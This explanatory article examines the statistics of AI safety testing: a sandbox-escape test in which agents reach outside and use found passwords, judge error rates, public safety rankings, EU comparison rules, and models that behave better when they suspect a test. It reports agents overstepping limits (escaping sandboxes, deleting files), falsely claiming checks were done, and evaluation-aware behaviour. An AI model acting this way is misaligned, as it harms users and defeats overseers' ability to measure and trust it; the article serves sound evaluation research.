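In late November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described a separate test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a password. Faisal reports that it has more than 1,700 fixed scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox, and that the results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but they used what they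 found, in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6 to 1.6%. On this stricter measure, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

If all 1,700 scenarios are independent, the gap between 0.6% and 1.6% is 2.8 standard errors, which looks significant. But each sandbox appears in about 65 scenarios, and a model that finds a weakness in one may exploit it repeatedly. If results from the same sandbox had a correlation of just 0.05, the 1,700 scenarios would contain about as much information as 400 independent ones, and the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors.

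Instructions strongly affected how often the models reached outside their sandbox. When the system prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, every model became 68 to 96% less likely to do so. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by at most 6 percentage points. If two companies test their models under different system prompts, the difference in their results may come entirely from the prompts.

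*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands together cut the stricter failure rate to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. That 0.1% is about two scenarios, which is not significantly different from zero. This test therefore gives a company that adopts all three measures little basis for choosing one model over another. The company can't assume the models are equally safe either, since a model with no failures in 1,700 scenarios could still have a failure rate as high as 0.18%, or about 0.75% if the scenarios provide only as much information as 400 independent ones. According to 杨, Anthropic warned against reading any of these figures as the risk in real use.

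### How a judge can reverse a safety order

Judges make mistakes, and when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real ones. If a judge catches a share *s* of real failures and raises a false alarm on a share *f* of harmless answers, a model with a true failure rate *t* gets a measured rate of

*s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose model A often quotes a dangerous command while explaining why it won't run it, and the judge sometimes mistakes this for a failure.

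| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 2% |
| Real failures caught | 90% | 90% |
| False alarms on harmless answers | 2% | 1% |
| Measured failure rate | 2.88% | 2.78% |

B fails twice as often as A but ranks as safer. With an accurate judge, about 2,300 scenarios per model would be enough to detect the true difference. With this judge, it would take about 431,000 scenarios to detect a difference, and B would wrongly appear safer.

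If *s* and *f* are known for each model, the true rate is (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). This gives 0.88%/0.88 = 1% for A and 1.78%/0.89 = 2% for B. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within 0.3 percentage points, people would have to check more than 8,000 harmless answers.

Having people review every answer the judge flags takes less work. With 10,000 answers per model, the judge flags 288 of A's and 278 of B's. Reviewers would find 90 real failures among A's flagged answers and 180 among B's, so 566 checks would be enough to rank the two models correctly.

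Failures that the judge misses are harder to find. Model A has 10 among its 9,712 unflagged answers, and model B has 20 among 9,722. If reviewers checked 500 unflagged answers from one model and found no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or about 58 missed failures. Reviewers can test the judge more efficiently by giving it known failures from each model and counting how many it catches. With 200 examples per model and a true catch rate of 90%, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points. The examples should resemble the failures that matter most, because a judge that catches deleted files may miss a quietly falsified result.

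### Public safety rankings

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions in which real users gave agents tasks. Signals that lower a model's place include unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Failures include deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks that never took place. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models.

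If the sessions were divided evenly, each model had about 3,300. At a failure rate of 1%, the margin of error would be ±0.34 percentage points for one model and ±0.48 for the difference between two, so the index could not reliably distinguish a model with a rate of 1.0% from one with a rate of 1.4%. Some sessions give a model no opportunity to do serious damage. In one set of 128,244 sessions, Arena found that agents ran commands on a computer in 41.1%. If the same share applied here, each model would have had about 1,370 such sessions, and a model that ran no unauthorised commands in them could still have a true rate of 0.22%. A user with a badly configured project could also cause several failures for one model and none for another.

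A safety index has to combine different kinds of failure, so its ranking can depend on how it weights them. Suppose model A takes unauthorised actions in 0.5% of sessions and makes false claims in 4%, while model B takes unauthorised actions in 1.5% and makes false claims in 2%. B is safer if both failures count equally, but A is safer if an unauthorised action counts more than twice as much as a false claim. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that people use "misalignment" for behaviours that differ in seriousness and purpose, from ordinary errors to concealing information. A buyer should therefore look at the rate for each kind of failure before relying on a total.

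AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, grades models instead of ranking them. It sends each model thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories and compares its rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. A model gets "Very Good" if its rate is less than half the reference's, and "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's. Broad grades avoid ranking models on tiny differences, but a model near a boundary can still get either grade by chance. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a model to give unsafe answers less than 0.1% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 safe answers in a row to support that claim, and far more to support it for each category separately.

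HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers released in November 2024, averages scores from five existing benchmarks. One of them, SimpleSafetyTests, has only 100 prompts, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of 3%. Another, XSTest, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, which keeps a model from getting a perfect total by refusing everything.

These rankings measure different things, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) makes comparison easier by testing 37 behaviours in one framework, using multi-turn conversations in which someone pressures the model. Language models assign its graded scores, so agreement between the rankings on two behaviours could partly reflect the judges' preferences. Mythos 5 did far worse than its successors in both of Anthropic's sandbox tests, but a gap that large would show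 up on almost any related test.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour need stronger evidence before anyone uses them to decide on deployment or regulation. They criticise vague concepts, fragile datasets and a shortage of experiments that establish causes. Testing models on more scenarios would not help with any of these problems. UK AISI has tried to establish causes by changing one feature of a model's environment at a time and measuring how often the model then breaks the rules. If a clearer instruction stops a model from deleting messages, for example, the earlier deletions may have been a misunderstanding.

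### Rules that compare models

Some rules make a developer's obligations depend on a comparison with another model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a developer that classifies a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. The model it is compared with must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must know that model's design and safeguards well. On relevant benchmarks, where a lower score means a less dangerous model, the new model must score no higher than the older one, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known differences between the two models that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

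Without that margin, an exact copy of the reference model would score no higher than the original on all ten independent benchmarks only about once in a thousand attempts, ignoring ties. But if "margin of error" means the width of the confidence interval, a developer could pass more easily by running a smaller test. A non-inferiority test avoids both problems if the developer sets the margin Δ in advance, based on how much additional risk would be acceptable.

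Small losses can also add up over a series of such comparisons. If the test allows each new model to be one point worse than the last, the fifth could pass and still be four points worse than the first. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI committed to first confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Comparing the two sets of safeguards requires evidence about the competitor's, which OpenAI can see only from outside.

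To compare the safety of two companies' products, testers should send the same dangerous requests to the versions that customers use, because testing only the underlying models can mislead. Pogorelec reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one model but differ in their safeguards, and that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. The testers should also be independent of both companies, or at least let outsiders choose the requests. A company that builds its test from attacks it has already fixed will make its own product look safer.

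### Models that suspect a test

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose model A fails 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 0.5% when it suspects a test, while model B always fails 2% of the time. If A suspects a test in 90% of test scenarios, its measured failure rate is 0.95%, and it ranks as safer than B. If A suspects a test in only 10% of real sessions, it fails 4.6% of the time in use, more than twice B's rate, and running more test scenarios would not correct the ranking.

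These figures are invented, because nobody knows how much such suspicion changes behaviour. A model may consider the possibility and still act as it otherwise would.

XenoSpectrum reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but that they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. According to 杨, Anthropic thinks training on boundaries may explain part of the improvement on Siren, but has not fully established the cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

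Testers can set aside the runs in which a model mentions being tested and compare the failure rates in the rest. Anthropic chose its main case studies this way for one investigation, but warned that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. After UK AISI made its alignment tests more realistic, it found that models could still reliably tell them from ordinary use when asked.

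Records of real use can partly check a safety test's results. If a model never failed in 300 tests but reviewers find 12 failures in 400 similar real sessions, the failure rate in use is about 3%. That is well above the upper limit of about 1% implied by the test, so the test should not determine the model's rank. This comparison works only for failures common enough to appear in the reviewed sessions. It is unsuitable for rare, severe failures because the harm would occur before reviewers could count them.
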